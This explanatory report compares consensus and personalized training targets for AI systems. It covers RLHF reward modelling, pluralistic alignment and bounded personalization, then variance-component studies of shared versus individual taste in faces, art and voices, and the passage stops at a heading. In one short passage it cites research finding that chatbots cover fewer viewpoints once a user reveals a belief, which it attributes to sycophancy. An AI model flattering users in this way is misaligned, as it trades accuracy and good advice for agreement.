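# Which AI outputs should follow a common standard and which should follow the individual user

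## What is the choice between a common standard and a personal one?

Companies that build chatbots and image generators train them partly on people's judgments of their outputs, so they have to decide whose judgments to use. One option is a consensus target, a training goal that is the same for all users. It is usually the average or majority judgment of many raters, but sometimes it is a written standard. The other option is personalization, which fits the output to one user's preferences, whether the user states them or the system infers them. The better option may depend on the type of output, and may differ between a poem and a medical fact.

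*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how users' preferences can conflict. One user wants a reply that affirms their faith, while another wants a secular reply about healing taking time. Neither reply is a mistake, but each would disappoint the other user. In contrast, the question "Which smartphone company is the biggest?", an example from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has one answer once users agree on a measure, such as phones sold last year. A chatbot should then give Samsung owners and Apple owners the same answer.

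### How pooling produces a single standard

The usual way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects prompts, generates several responses to each, and asks raters which response they prefer. The developer then fits a separate model, called a reward model, to these choices so that it can score any response, and trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

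The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and r is the score. Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to pick either response, and a one-point lead means that they pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Fitting means adjusting r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

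A reward model's score depends on the prompt and the response, not on the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context" because it shapes the data but is never an input to the model. Even when raters disagree, the model has to produce one ranking for all of them.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a simple case. Say 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. In the pooled data the direct answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the best fit gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. That is a narrow lead, and a fair record of a divided group. But the next step of training looks for the highest score, and a narrow lead is enough to win. Pushed far enough, the chatbot gives the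 direct answer every time, and 40% of users always get the one they would have rejected. (Developers often add a penalty that holds the chatbot near its earlier behaviour, which softens the effect.)

The same 60% could come from raters who are all mildly torn and each pick the direct answer six times in ten. The pooled records would look identical, but with no minority to serve, personalization would bring no benefit. Pooling therefore loses the difference between people who disagree with each other and people who waver. Gârbacea's claim that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones seems too strong, since unanimity produces a wide lead and an even split produces none.

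With more than two responses, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the example included a direct answer, a lightly hedged one and a heavily hedged one, and that the 60% ranked them in that order while the 40% ranked them light, heavy, direct. The direct answer would win 60% of its comparisons. The lightly hedged one would win 40% against the direct answer and 100% against the heavily hedged one, an average of 70%, so it would rank first even though most raters prefer the direct answer. Pooling can therefore impose either the majority's favourite or a compromise that fewer people rank first, depending partly on which other responses were in the set.

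Pairwise choices also don't record how much each rater cares. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose something they need to afford college. If 80% of customers gained one point each and 20% lost ten each, the average customer would be 1.2 points worse off, but the comparisons would still favour omitting the grant.

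A minority's views can be excluded even before anyone votes, because raters cannot choose a reply they are not shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models to everyday prompts and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply leaning towards traditional values. Prompting a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

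The raters behind a consensus target may be very few. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) criticizes a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project it examined, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%. The paper describes the result as implicit personalization to the tastes of those raters. So a consensus target in practice can be far from what people in general judge good. Some complaints against it are about sampling, and a larger, more representative panel would fix those without any personalization.

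### What changes when the reward model includes the user

A user-conditioned reward model adds the user, u, as an input, so its score becomes r(x, y, u) and the same response can score high for one person and low for another. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a common standard to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build well enough, and a personal standard to a bespoke one.

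Cai and colleagues describe the main designs. Some feed information about the user, such as a short description or a record of past choices, into one shared model. Others store separate parameters for each user. Their own design builds each person's score from the same set of K base scores φ, mixed with personal weights w:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

If one base score tracked directness and another tracked caveats, a user from the 40% would have more weight on the caveats score. The base scores come out of training, though, and may not have such clear meanings. A new user starts with a common set of weights, which shift after a few comparisons.

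One person supplies only a few comparisons, and a model trained on those alone will overfit, treating accidents of a few choices as lasting tastes. Park and colleagues suggest grouping people whose choices look alike and having each group share a reward model. Each model then has more data but fits each member less closely. Reward models still have plenty of room for improvement. The best one covered by *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reached 75.94% accuracy at telling which response suited a particular user.

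### Options between the extremes

A developer who finds one standard too crude and one per person too hard could set one per country or culture. A study by Zhang and colleagues poses a serious problem for national standards. They surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four replies, three of which the researchers had curated to be either balanced or tilted towards one end of a value scale, such as secular against traditional. In every country most people's choices averaged out near the balanced middle, but a substantial share landed in each corner of the map of values, so a French standard would recreate the 60/40 problem within France. The researchers designed the replies to bring out these differences in values, so the result is weak evidence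 of how much the French differ over, say, the layout of a summary.

A model can also match the average across groups while being wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall average of 50%.

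Another option is a single answer that presents several views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a public regards as acceptable. For example, a chatbot asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets (Wu and Bodhwani's example) would give the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which can be conclusively verified or are accepted by nearly everyone, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or substantial support. If a developer draws the window of reasonable answers badly, the result is false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to an established one. Including several views also makes answers longer, and a grieving user probably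 does not want a survey of attitudes to grief.

Chatbots have not been especially good at representing the range of views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States to write their views on contested questions and then rate how well answers from eight models represented those views. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Each model covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints, and only 69% were covered by at least one model. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact scores are dated. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that coverage also shrinks once a user reveals a belief. It attributes the drop to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy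 or good advice.

A system could instead vary its answers to match how often people in a population give them, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. This suits simulated opinion polls but seems to work poorly for serving individual users. In the 60/40 case, users would get the answer they prefer 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if everyone got the majority's choice.

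The remaining form in their scheme is steerable pluralism, where the system faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes both cultural adaptation and personalization in this category. Wu and Bodhwani keep personalization separate, because accurately predicting one user's taste does not show that a system represents a population's disagreements. Keeping them separate seems more useful here, since the two goals need different tests.

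These options can also work in sequence. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying hard limits on safety, law and privacy first. The system would then ask a question if it lacks information that would change the answer. Where a stable disagreement over values remains, the system would present several positions, personalize, or leave the matter to a collective decision.

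### The case for personal preferences, and its limits

Gârbacea makes the most direct recent argument for moving away from pooled preferences. She argues that the "average user" may match no real person. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem does not carry over directly to reward models, and draws the weaker conclusion that every way of combining preferences involves a choice about values. People also hold many preferences at once. If users split 60/40 on each of directness, formality and length, and the splits are independent, only about 22% of them are in the majority on all three.

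She calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that the minority gains and nobody loses. That holds only if the system guesses each user's preference correctly. Suppose users are split 60/40 and the system guesses correctly three times in four. Then 75% of users get the answer they prefer, up from 60% with the common answer, but 15% of all users belong to the majority and lose the answer they used to have. The gain also depends on how divided users are. With a 90/10 split, the same accuracy would give 75% of users the answer they prefer, down from 90% with the common answer. A careful system could limit the losses by giving the common answer when unsure, but then fewer minority users would gain.

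Gârbacea herself considers another objection, about accountability. With a shared standard, users know what to expect and an auditor can test one system on behalf of everyone. If every user's model behaves differently, a regulator faces billions of variants, each with its own ways of failing. She replies that the choice between accountability and personalization is a false dichotomy. Under bounded personalization, which sets the same limits for everyone, a system can adapt its style and emphasis to the user while its standards for accuracy and safety stay fixed. She adds that pooled systems already behave inconsistently from one user to the next.

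She divides behaviours by whether they mainly affect the user or also affect others. She would let tone, length, format and technical level vary by user, but hold factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties to a common standard. For value-laden and sensitive topics, which fall in between, she would allow personalization with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

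The reply works for behaviour that an auditor can check against a fixed rule. It works less well for that middle group, where adapting to the user may itself be the problem and no single test transcript will reveal it. Someone also has to set the bounds. If every way of combining preferences involves a value choice, so does drawing one boundary for all users. Gârbacea's answer is to make that choice openly, through transparent deliberation that people can contest, but it remains a value choice.

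The idea of bounds goes back at least to Kirk and colleagues, who published a three-tier scheme in March 2023, when the main public chatbots did not yet adapt to individuals. The first tier is immutable restrictions, which the model provider must enforce, on content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material. The second is optional rules that a model or application provider sets for itself, such as requiring several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. The third is the user's own requirements, and no tier can override a higher one. A user may have a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but not a racist one. Beyond existing law, the scheme left open which principles should decide what belongs in each tier. Kirk and colleagues also admitted that a system is harder to monitor if it keeps changing and changes differently for each user, which concedes much of the auditing objection.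 In their 2024 version, limits may differ between companies, so they may be common only to one company's users. For example, one developer might permit personalization towards far-left or far-right values and another only towards centrist ones.

Both sides tend to conflate two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much people actually differ over a given kind of output. A 60/40 split in pooled choices cannot answer this, because it could reflect stable disagreement between raters or individual raters wavering. Psychologists can separate the two by asking the same people to rate the same items again. The second question is whether the difference should decide the output, which ratings alone cannot answer. If 40% of users sincerely and consistently preferred to hear the wrong company named as the biggest, the right answer would not change. Some stable preferences should also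 be overridden because the output would harm someone else.

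## How can the shared part of a judgment be measured?

To tell lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency in a single rater's judgments, psychologists split ratings into parts and estimate how much each contributes to the differences between ratings. Every rater has to judge every item (a crossed design), and do so at least twice. The items can be paintings, voices or chatbot replies.

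### The parts of a rating

Suppose people rate paintings from 1 to 7. The rating y that rater j gives painting i on occasion t is the sum of five terms:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

The general mean μ is the average of all the ratings. The item effect a is a painting's average rating minus μ, so it is positive for popular paintings. The rater effect b is a person's average rating minus μ, so it is positive for people who tend to give high scores. The rater-by-item effect c is one person's lasting reaction to one painting, beyond what a and b predict. Noise, e, is the part of a rating that does not recur when the same person rates the same painting again.

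For example, say the general mean is 4 and the painting is popular (+1). Anna is a strict rater (−0.5) who especially loves this painting (+2), but she is tired that day (noise of −0.5), so she gives it a 6. A week later the noise is +0.5 and she gives it a 7.

Researchers mostly care about how much each term varies across the whole study, which they measure as a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total:

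$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The item variance is the shared component. If raters had nothing in common, their high and low scores would cancel out and every painting would have about the same average, so large differences between the averages mean that raters rank the paintings alike to some extent. The rater-by-item variance is the individual component, which researchers in aesthetics call private taste.

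The rater variance is harder to interpret, because someone whose scores are all high may really like everything more or may just use the scale differently. For this reason, Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, leave it out of their estimate of individual differences, and note that this probably makes the estimate too low.

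### Why people have to rate the same items twice

Anna's rating of 6 is 1.5 points above the 4.5 that the painting's popularity and her strictness predict. One round of ratings is not enough to tell how much of that difference is taste.

The same gap appears in the variances. One round of ratings provides three useful quantities. The total variance is the sum of the four component variances. The covariance between two people's scores for the same painting (how far they rise and fall together) equals the item variance, because the two scores have only the painting in common. The covariance between one person's scores for two different paintings equals the rater variance. These three equations have four unknowns, so subtracting the item and rater variances from the total gives only the sum of the individual and noise variances.

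A second round adds the missing equation:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_{ij1}, y_{ij2}) = \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}}$$

When a person scores the same painting twice, the two scores differ only by noise. Subtracting the item and rater variances from the variance they share leaves only the individual component.

The time between rounds affects what counts as noise. If the second round comes too soon, people may remember and repeat their first answers, so random variation in those answers can be mistaken for taste. After a long wait, people's tastes may really have changed, and the changes look like noise. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) ran both rounds in one sitting but didn't tell raters in advance about the second, so they had less reason to memorize their answers.

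### The beholder index

The beholder index puts the individual and shared components into one number. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced it in 2006, in a study of facial attractiveness, borrowing the method from the theory of test reliability. It comes in two versions, because of the uncertainty about the rater effect:

$$bi_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}}} \qquad bi_2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}$$

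The first measure treats the rater effect as meaningless, while the second counts it as taste. Both exclude noise and run from 0, where lasting preferences are entirely shared, to 1, where they are entirely individual.

The bi₁ version seems better for choosing between a common standard and a personal one because it excludes the rater effect. A user who scores every image two points lower than everyone else still has the same favourite, so the rater effect gives a developer no reason to show that user a different image. Choices between pairs of responses, the usual training data for reward models, don't record this effect.

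### Abstract paintings and men's faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the index to compare ratings of art and faces. They had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness on seven-point scales. The women returned a week later and rated everything again. The researchers told half of them to follow their personal taste and the other half to rate each item as people in general would.

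| Component | Artworks, own taste | Artworks, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item (shared) | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Rater-by-item (individual) | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Rater | 0.380 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Noise | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| bi₁ | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| bi₂ | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The table omits some small components for the session. For women rating artworks by their own taste, bi₁ is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74. For faces it is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179), or 0.36. So about three quarters of lasting taste in these artworks was individual, compared with just over a third for the faces. Leder and colleagues at one point mistakenly call the figure for artworks a share of total variance. The individual component made up 46.5% of total variance, which also includes noise and the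 rater effect.

Without the second session, noise would have counted as individual taste, and the index would have been about 0.81 for artworks and 0.50 for faces. Taste in faces would have looked evenly split between shared and individual.

The components also show the most that personalization could add. Leaving aside the rater and session effects, perfectly predicting each artwork's average rating would account for 19% of the variation in individual ratings (0.460 out of 2.455). Also knowing each woman's lasting taste perfectly would raise that to 73%, and the remaining 27% is noise that no system could predict. For faces, the average alone would account for 50%, and lasting taste would raise that to 79%. Personalization could therefore improve predictions much more for artworks than for faces.

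Asking women to rate as others would lowered the index for both faces and artworks, but for different reasons. With faces, the shared component grew from 1.179 to 1.432. The women seem to have had a common idea of what others find attractive, and it was accurate, since the two groups' average scores for each face correlated at 0.98. With artworks, the correlation was only 0.64. The shared component barely changed, while the individual component shrank and noise grew, which looks more like guessing than knowledge of a common standard. The women also assumed that others are more generous, and gave both artworks and faces higher scores on average than the own-taste group did.

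If developers ask raters which reply is "better", rather than which one they would like to receive, the individual component might shrink even though what the raters want hasn't changed.

Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error because, they said, the usual ones describe variance estimates badly. They also didn't test whether the difference between artworks and faces was larger than expected by chance. The own-taste figures come from only about 47 women aged 19 to 33, and tastes could easily differ more in a broader group.

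### Why a high alpha can hide disagreement

Many studies report a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, as evidence that raters agree, but alpha can be high when individual raters agree only weakly. For the artworks, Leder and colleagues found an alpha of 0.92, although the ratings of pairs of women correlated at only about 0.2 on average.

Both numbers are right. When raters spread their scores about equally widely, alpha depends on the number of raters k and the average correlation between pairs r̄:

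$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 47 raters and a correlation of 0.2 between them, alpha is 0.92. It would be 0.71 with ten such raters and more than 0.99 with a thousand, even though any two raters would agree no more than before.

Kramer and colleagues tested this with a question on which people have no reason to agree. Ten students rated how much each of 200 strangers and celebrities looked like their own mother or father. For the strangers, the ratings from pairs of students correlated at 0.08, but alpha was 0.48. With 80 raters, a correlation of 0.10 would give an alpha of 0.90.

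Alpha is still useful if interpreted correctly. Todorov, Oh and colleagues describe it in *Face evaluation* as the expected correlation between the average ratings of two samples of the same size. A high alpha therefore means that a new panel of similar raters would give a developer nearly the same consensus target, but it is not evidence that the target suits individual users.

A more informative method compares the average correlation between raters with test-retest reliability, or how closely a person's second ratings match their first. Raters can hardly agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, so test-retest reliability sets a ceiling on the correlation between raters. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, ratings of how masculine or feminine strangers looked had a test-retest reliability of 0.87 and an average correlation between raters of 0.79, which leaves little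 room for individual differences. The gap was wider for dominance, at 0.62 and 0.37.

If raters use the scale in the same way, bi₁ is 1 minus the ratio of the two correlations. The artworks had a test-retest reliability of 0.71, so this shortcut gives 1 − 0.20/0.71, or 0.72, close to the 0.74 from the full analysis. The shortcut works less well for the masculinity ratings, where it gives 0.09 and the full analysis gave 0.21, possibly because raters differ in how widely they spread their scores. If one person rates the faces between 1 and 7 and another rates them in the same order between 3 and 5, their ratings can correlate perfectly. But the second person gives the most masculine faces lower scores and the most feminine faces higher scores than the first does, and the full analysis counts these differences in scale use as individual taste.

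### How far to trust the index

A team at Princeton University tested the method in three studies. In the first, 124 people recruited online each rated the beauty of 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects or 50 grids of randomly coloured squares. They rated every item twice.

| Items | Correlation with own earlier ratings | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.003 |
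| Random patterns | 0.07 | −0.002 |

Raters didn't agree about either the objects or the patterns, so a single round of ratings would have made the two look the same. The second round showed that people had lasting individual tastes in the objects but almost none in the patterns. In the analysis of components, the shared component was close to zero for both, and the individual component was large only for the objects. Personalization could therefore help someone choose an object, but there would be almost nothing to learn about their taste in patterns.

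The patterns also give a reason to prefer bi₁. Their rater component was fairly large even though people could not reproduce their own ratings. Some people simply gave higher scores than others, and bi₂ would count that as taste. But bi₁ isn't much use here either, because there was so little lasting preference of any kind that it divides one number near zero by another. A beholder index therefore needs a test-retest figure beside it.

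The Princeton team subtracts the beholder index from 1 before reporting it, so a higher value in their graphs and results means more shared taste, the opposite of what it means here and in Leder and colleagues.

Another of the studies reanalysed data from 19 students who had rated the beauty of 66 faces ten times each, to find out how many rounds are enough. With all ten rounds, the index was about 0.5. With only two, it ranged from .39 to .62 (.38 to .61 in the usual direction), depending on which two the team used. The estimates settled after about six rounds. Psychologists usually collect two rounds at most, so the index for the same people can fall on either side of an even split.

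That range is wide, but the gap between 0.74 for artworks and 0.36 for faces is wider, and the Vienna figures came from more raters. This kind of error probably doesn't explain the contrast between paintings and faces, though it may explain small differences between studies of faces. Kramer and colleagues found a bi₁ of 0.31 for the attractiveness of strangers, against 0.49 in one of Hönekopp's experiments, and suggested that this was because the faces in their study covered a wider range of ages. That is plausible, but with ten raters and two rounds, some of the gap could be due to chance.

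The Princeton team also simulated 356,400 sets of ratings with different numbers of raters and items. Precision improved more slowly beyond about 60 raters and 30 items. Extra raters could not make up for too few items. With ten items, even 100 raters estimated test-retest reliability no more precisely than 20 raters with 20 items. In general, adding items made the estimate of the shared component more precise, and adding raters did the same for the individual component. Studies of AI outputs may need different numbers, since the simulations assumed a limited range of items.

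Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty directly. Lavan and Sutherland used a bootstrap, generating many artificial datasets from the fitted model and measuring how much the components varied between them. They treated two components as different only where their 95% intervals did not overlap. For many judgments, including how trustworthy a voice sounded in their first experiment, the intervals for the shared and individual components overlapped, so they could not tell which was larger.

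### What moves the index when tastes stay the same

The beholder index is a ratio, so it falls when the items being judged differ more, even if people's tastes stay the same. In the Princeton team's example, people would agree on whether a supermodel or a goblin is more attractive, but might split over two supermodels.

The effect can be large. If the average scores of the faces in Vienna had been half as spread out, their variance would have been a quarter as large, about 0.295 instead of 1.179. With the individual component still at 0.677, bi₁ would have risen from 0.36 to 0.70, close to the 0.74 for abstract art. With twice the spread, it would have fallen to about 0.13. Leder and colleagues were aware of the problem and used pilot ratings to choose items that ranged from disliked to liked. This protects against an artificially high index, but it also means that 0.74 and 0.36 partly reflect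 how the researchers built the two sets.

Real data show the same thing. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) found in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* that more diverse face images increased the shared part of judgments. Lavan and Sutherland ran one experiment with speakers and faces aged from their 20s to their 60s and another with a narrower range, from the 20s to the 40s. The shared part of judgments of age and health was smaller in the second experiment, for both voices and faces. The narrower age range is a likely explanation, but it isn't proven, because the experiments also used different raters and the voices were in German in the first and English in the second.

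Variety can also increase the individual component. The first experiment used studio recordings of the same two words of a greeting, while the second used clips of people talking in interviews. The individual component was larger for the interview clips on all eight characteristics that listeners judged. Lavan and Sutherland suggest that natural speech gave listeners more information for forming a consistent personal impression. Tests with simplified items may therefore fail to detect differences between people that would appear in ordinary use.

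For AI outputs, the choice of test set could determine the measured level of agreement. If the set mixes fluent replies with broken ones, people would agree strongly, but mostly about which replies are broken. The result would reveal little about whether they agree on the good replies, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

The response scale may also matter. An earlier version of the work on faces, *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023), reported more shared variance when people answered yes or no than when they used a multi-point scale. The abstract of the published article mentions only the type of judgment and the diversity of the faces, so the result about scales deserves less weight. It is still a reason for caution in applying results from seven-point ratings to reward models, which usually learn from choices between two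 responses.

The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov found that shared variance was larger than individual variance for simple judgments that people can read directly from a face, such as masculinity, but smaller for more complex judgments, such as trustworthiness. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) gives figures from 99 people who judged 120 neutral faces. The shared component accounted for about 60% of the variance in judgments of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness. The individual component for trustworthiness was around 20%, or 65% with the rater effect included. Those figures imply a bi₁ of at least 0.83 for trustworthiness, whereas even bi₂ would be below 0.25 for masculinity.

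The computer-generated objects from Princeton are an even clearer example. People did not agree at all about which were beautiful, but they agreed very strongly about which looked dangerous. Whether people agree about AI images therefore depends on what they are asked to judge. Users might agree on which image looks realistic but disagree on which they would hang on a wall.

Studies that ask the same question can get very different results. Kramer and colleagues also asked about trustworthiness, and their figures for strangers' faces correspond to a bi₁ of 0.41, half the value just mentioned. Their photos came from a web search and included smiles, which people tend to read as a sign of trustworthiness, so the expressions may have created agreement that neutral faces do not. Using only ten raters could also explain part of the gap. General variety among the photos is probably not the whole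 reason, because Todorov and colleagues report that individual differences, including the rater effect, exceeded shared ones even for neutral faces that varied widely in background, clothing and camera angle.

### Differences of emphasis and reversals of taste

Two groups can have the same beholder index and still disagree in different ways. Suppose people's liking for a painting depends only on how realistic it is, and each person gives realism some weight. In one group, half the people give it no weight and the other half give it a large positive weight. In another, the weights follow a bell curve with the same average and spread. Both groups have a bi₁ of 0.5 because the variance of the weights equals the square of their average. If a developer showed everyone realistic paintings, nobody in the first group would be disappointed, but about 16% of the second group would be, because their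 weights are negative and they prefer less realistic paintings.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tests for this difference in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. It compares models that predict a person's ratings from a few of that person's judgments. In the simplest model, everyone has the same taste. The next allows people to put more or less weight on each shared quality, but not reverse its direction. Another allows reversals, and the last also allows personal reactions to single items that no shared quality explains. If allowing reversals improves the predictions for new people, some of them probably have reversed tastes.

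For faces, differences of emphasis were generally enough to explain how people's ratings varied. In a dataset of 2,501 people rating attractiveness, only 1.6% had weights that pointed against the group's overall. For artworks, the model that allowed for reversed preferences predicted ratings better, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the group on whether they preferred abstract or figurative work. These raters were at one end of a continuous range and did not form a separate group. The proportion was much smaller when other raters judged the same artworks, so the art alone cannot determine it.

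A high beholder index does not by itself mean that many people have reversed tastes. Jokes had the weakest shared preferences of all the datasets, but allowing reversals improved predictions for them only slightly. That small improvement does not show that reversals are rare for jokes because, as Higashi points out, the model without reversals learns which qualities to use and can therefore account for part of a reversal.

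## In which aesthetic domains do people agree?

People agree most about faces and landscapes and least about abstract art. Everyday photographs and voices mostly fall in between. Several studies support this order, but they measure agreement in different ways, so their figures are easy to misread when compared.

### Faces

In *Once more*, Hönekopp (2006) objected that experts on facial attractiveness had taken a high Cronbach's alpha as proof of a common standard. In three experiments with different mixes of faces and raters, he found that individual taste influenced attractiveness judgments about as much as shared taste.

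*Beholding Beauty* (Rigotti, 2014) describes the first of these experiments. Hönekopp photographed people in Münster, Germany, with neutral expressions and without glasses. Raters looked through all the faces once to decide how to use the scale, then rated each one from 1 to 7. They repeated this a week later.

Leder and colleagues found a beholder index of 0.36 for men's faces in Vienna, which is less individual than an even split. The choice of faces and raters probably explains part of the gap. *Facial attractiveness*, a review that draws on Hönekopp's results, reports that individual taste counts for more when the raters are ethnically mixed or the faces are alike. The users of a large AI system are more mixed than the raters in these studies, so their tastes in faces may differ more.

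### Landscapes, buildings and artworks

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of image, with different people judging each kind. It measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else, then averaging those correlations. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the results from the published data and reported average correlations of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for the interiors of buildings, 0.38 for exteriors and 0.31 for artworks.

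These numbers are higher than correlations between pairs of raters would be, because averaging over many people removes most individual quirks. With a large group, the correlation between two raters is roughly the square of the corresponding number above, or about 0.72 for faces, 0.36 for landscapes and 0.10 for artworks.

The first experiment could not rule out that the people who judged landscapes had more conventional tastes than the people who judged buildings. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and the exteriors of buildings, the two best-matched domains. They still agreed significantly more about the landscapes.

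Vessel and colleagues found similar test-retest reliability in all the domains, so noise doesn't explain the difference either. People's tastes in buildings and artworks were about as stable as their tastes in faces, but varied more from person to person.

The pattern also appeared in people's behaviour. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), a press release about the study, describes a task in which participants could keep an image on the screen for longer by rapidly pressing keys. Faces again produced the most agreement, followed by landscapes. The press release overstates the disagreement about art when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. That would require a negative correlation between people's ratings, and the correlation for artworks was positive, though low.

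People agree much more about some man-made things than they do about artworks. *On the beauty of vases* used the same measure and found agreement of 0.64 for the shapes of vases, slightly above the figure for landscapes. The vases' average ratings ranged widely, from 15 to 71, which would have raised the agreement.

### Singing and speaking voices

Bruder and colleagues tested whether the pattern for images also holds for sound. They used recordings of 22 classically trained female singers from Brazil. Each woman sang three melodies as a lullaby, as a pop song and as an opera aria. She also spoke the words as if to an adult audience and as if to a small child. Sixty-two people in Frankfurt, aged 22 to 85, rated how much they liked each of the 330 recordings, and rated them all again within two weeks.

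Individual taste outweighed shared taste in every style. The beholder index (bi₁) was 0.59 for speech to a child, 0.61 for both lullabies and opera, 0.74 for pop singing and 0.75 for speech to adults. The last two figures match the index for abstract paintings in Vienna. The listeners were also less consistent than the Vienna raters. Their test-retest correlation averaged 0.49, so about half of the variation in a typical person's ratings was noise.

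People agreed most about speech to a child because most of them disliked it. It had the lowest average rating of the five styles, 3.8 out of 9, and some participants said afterwards that the baby talk was annoying. In a case like this, a common standard can rule out what most people dislike, even if it can't identify anyone's favourite.

How much people liked a woman's speech to adults was almost unrelated to how much they liked her speech to a child (a correlation of −0.07 between the average ratings). Ratings of the three singing styles were more closely related, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71. A company that chose the most popular voice for reading the news therefore could not assume that people would also like it for bedtime stories.

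The figures for speech are only a rough guide to how users would judge a chatbot's voice. The women spoke Portuguese, the listeners were in Germany, and the adult-directed speech was closer to declamation than to conversation. The women were also all highly trained, so the set contained few bad voices, and a narrow range of quality raises the index. Earlier studies of speaking voices asked about attractiveness instead of liking, and they generally found more agreement. Their values for Kendall's W, which measures how alike people's rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.19 to 0.62, while Bruder and colleagues found 0.14 for speech to adults.

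### Everyday photographs

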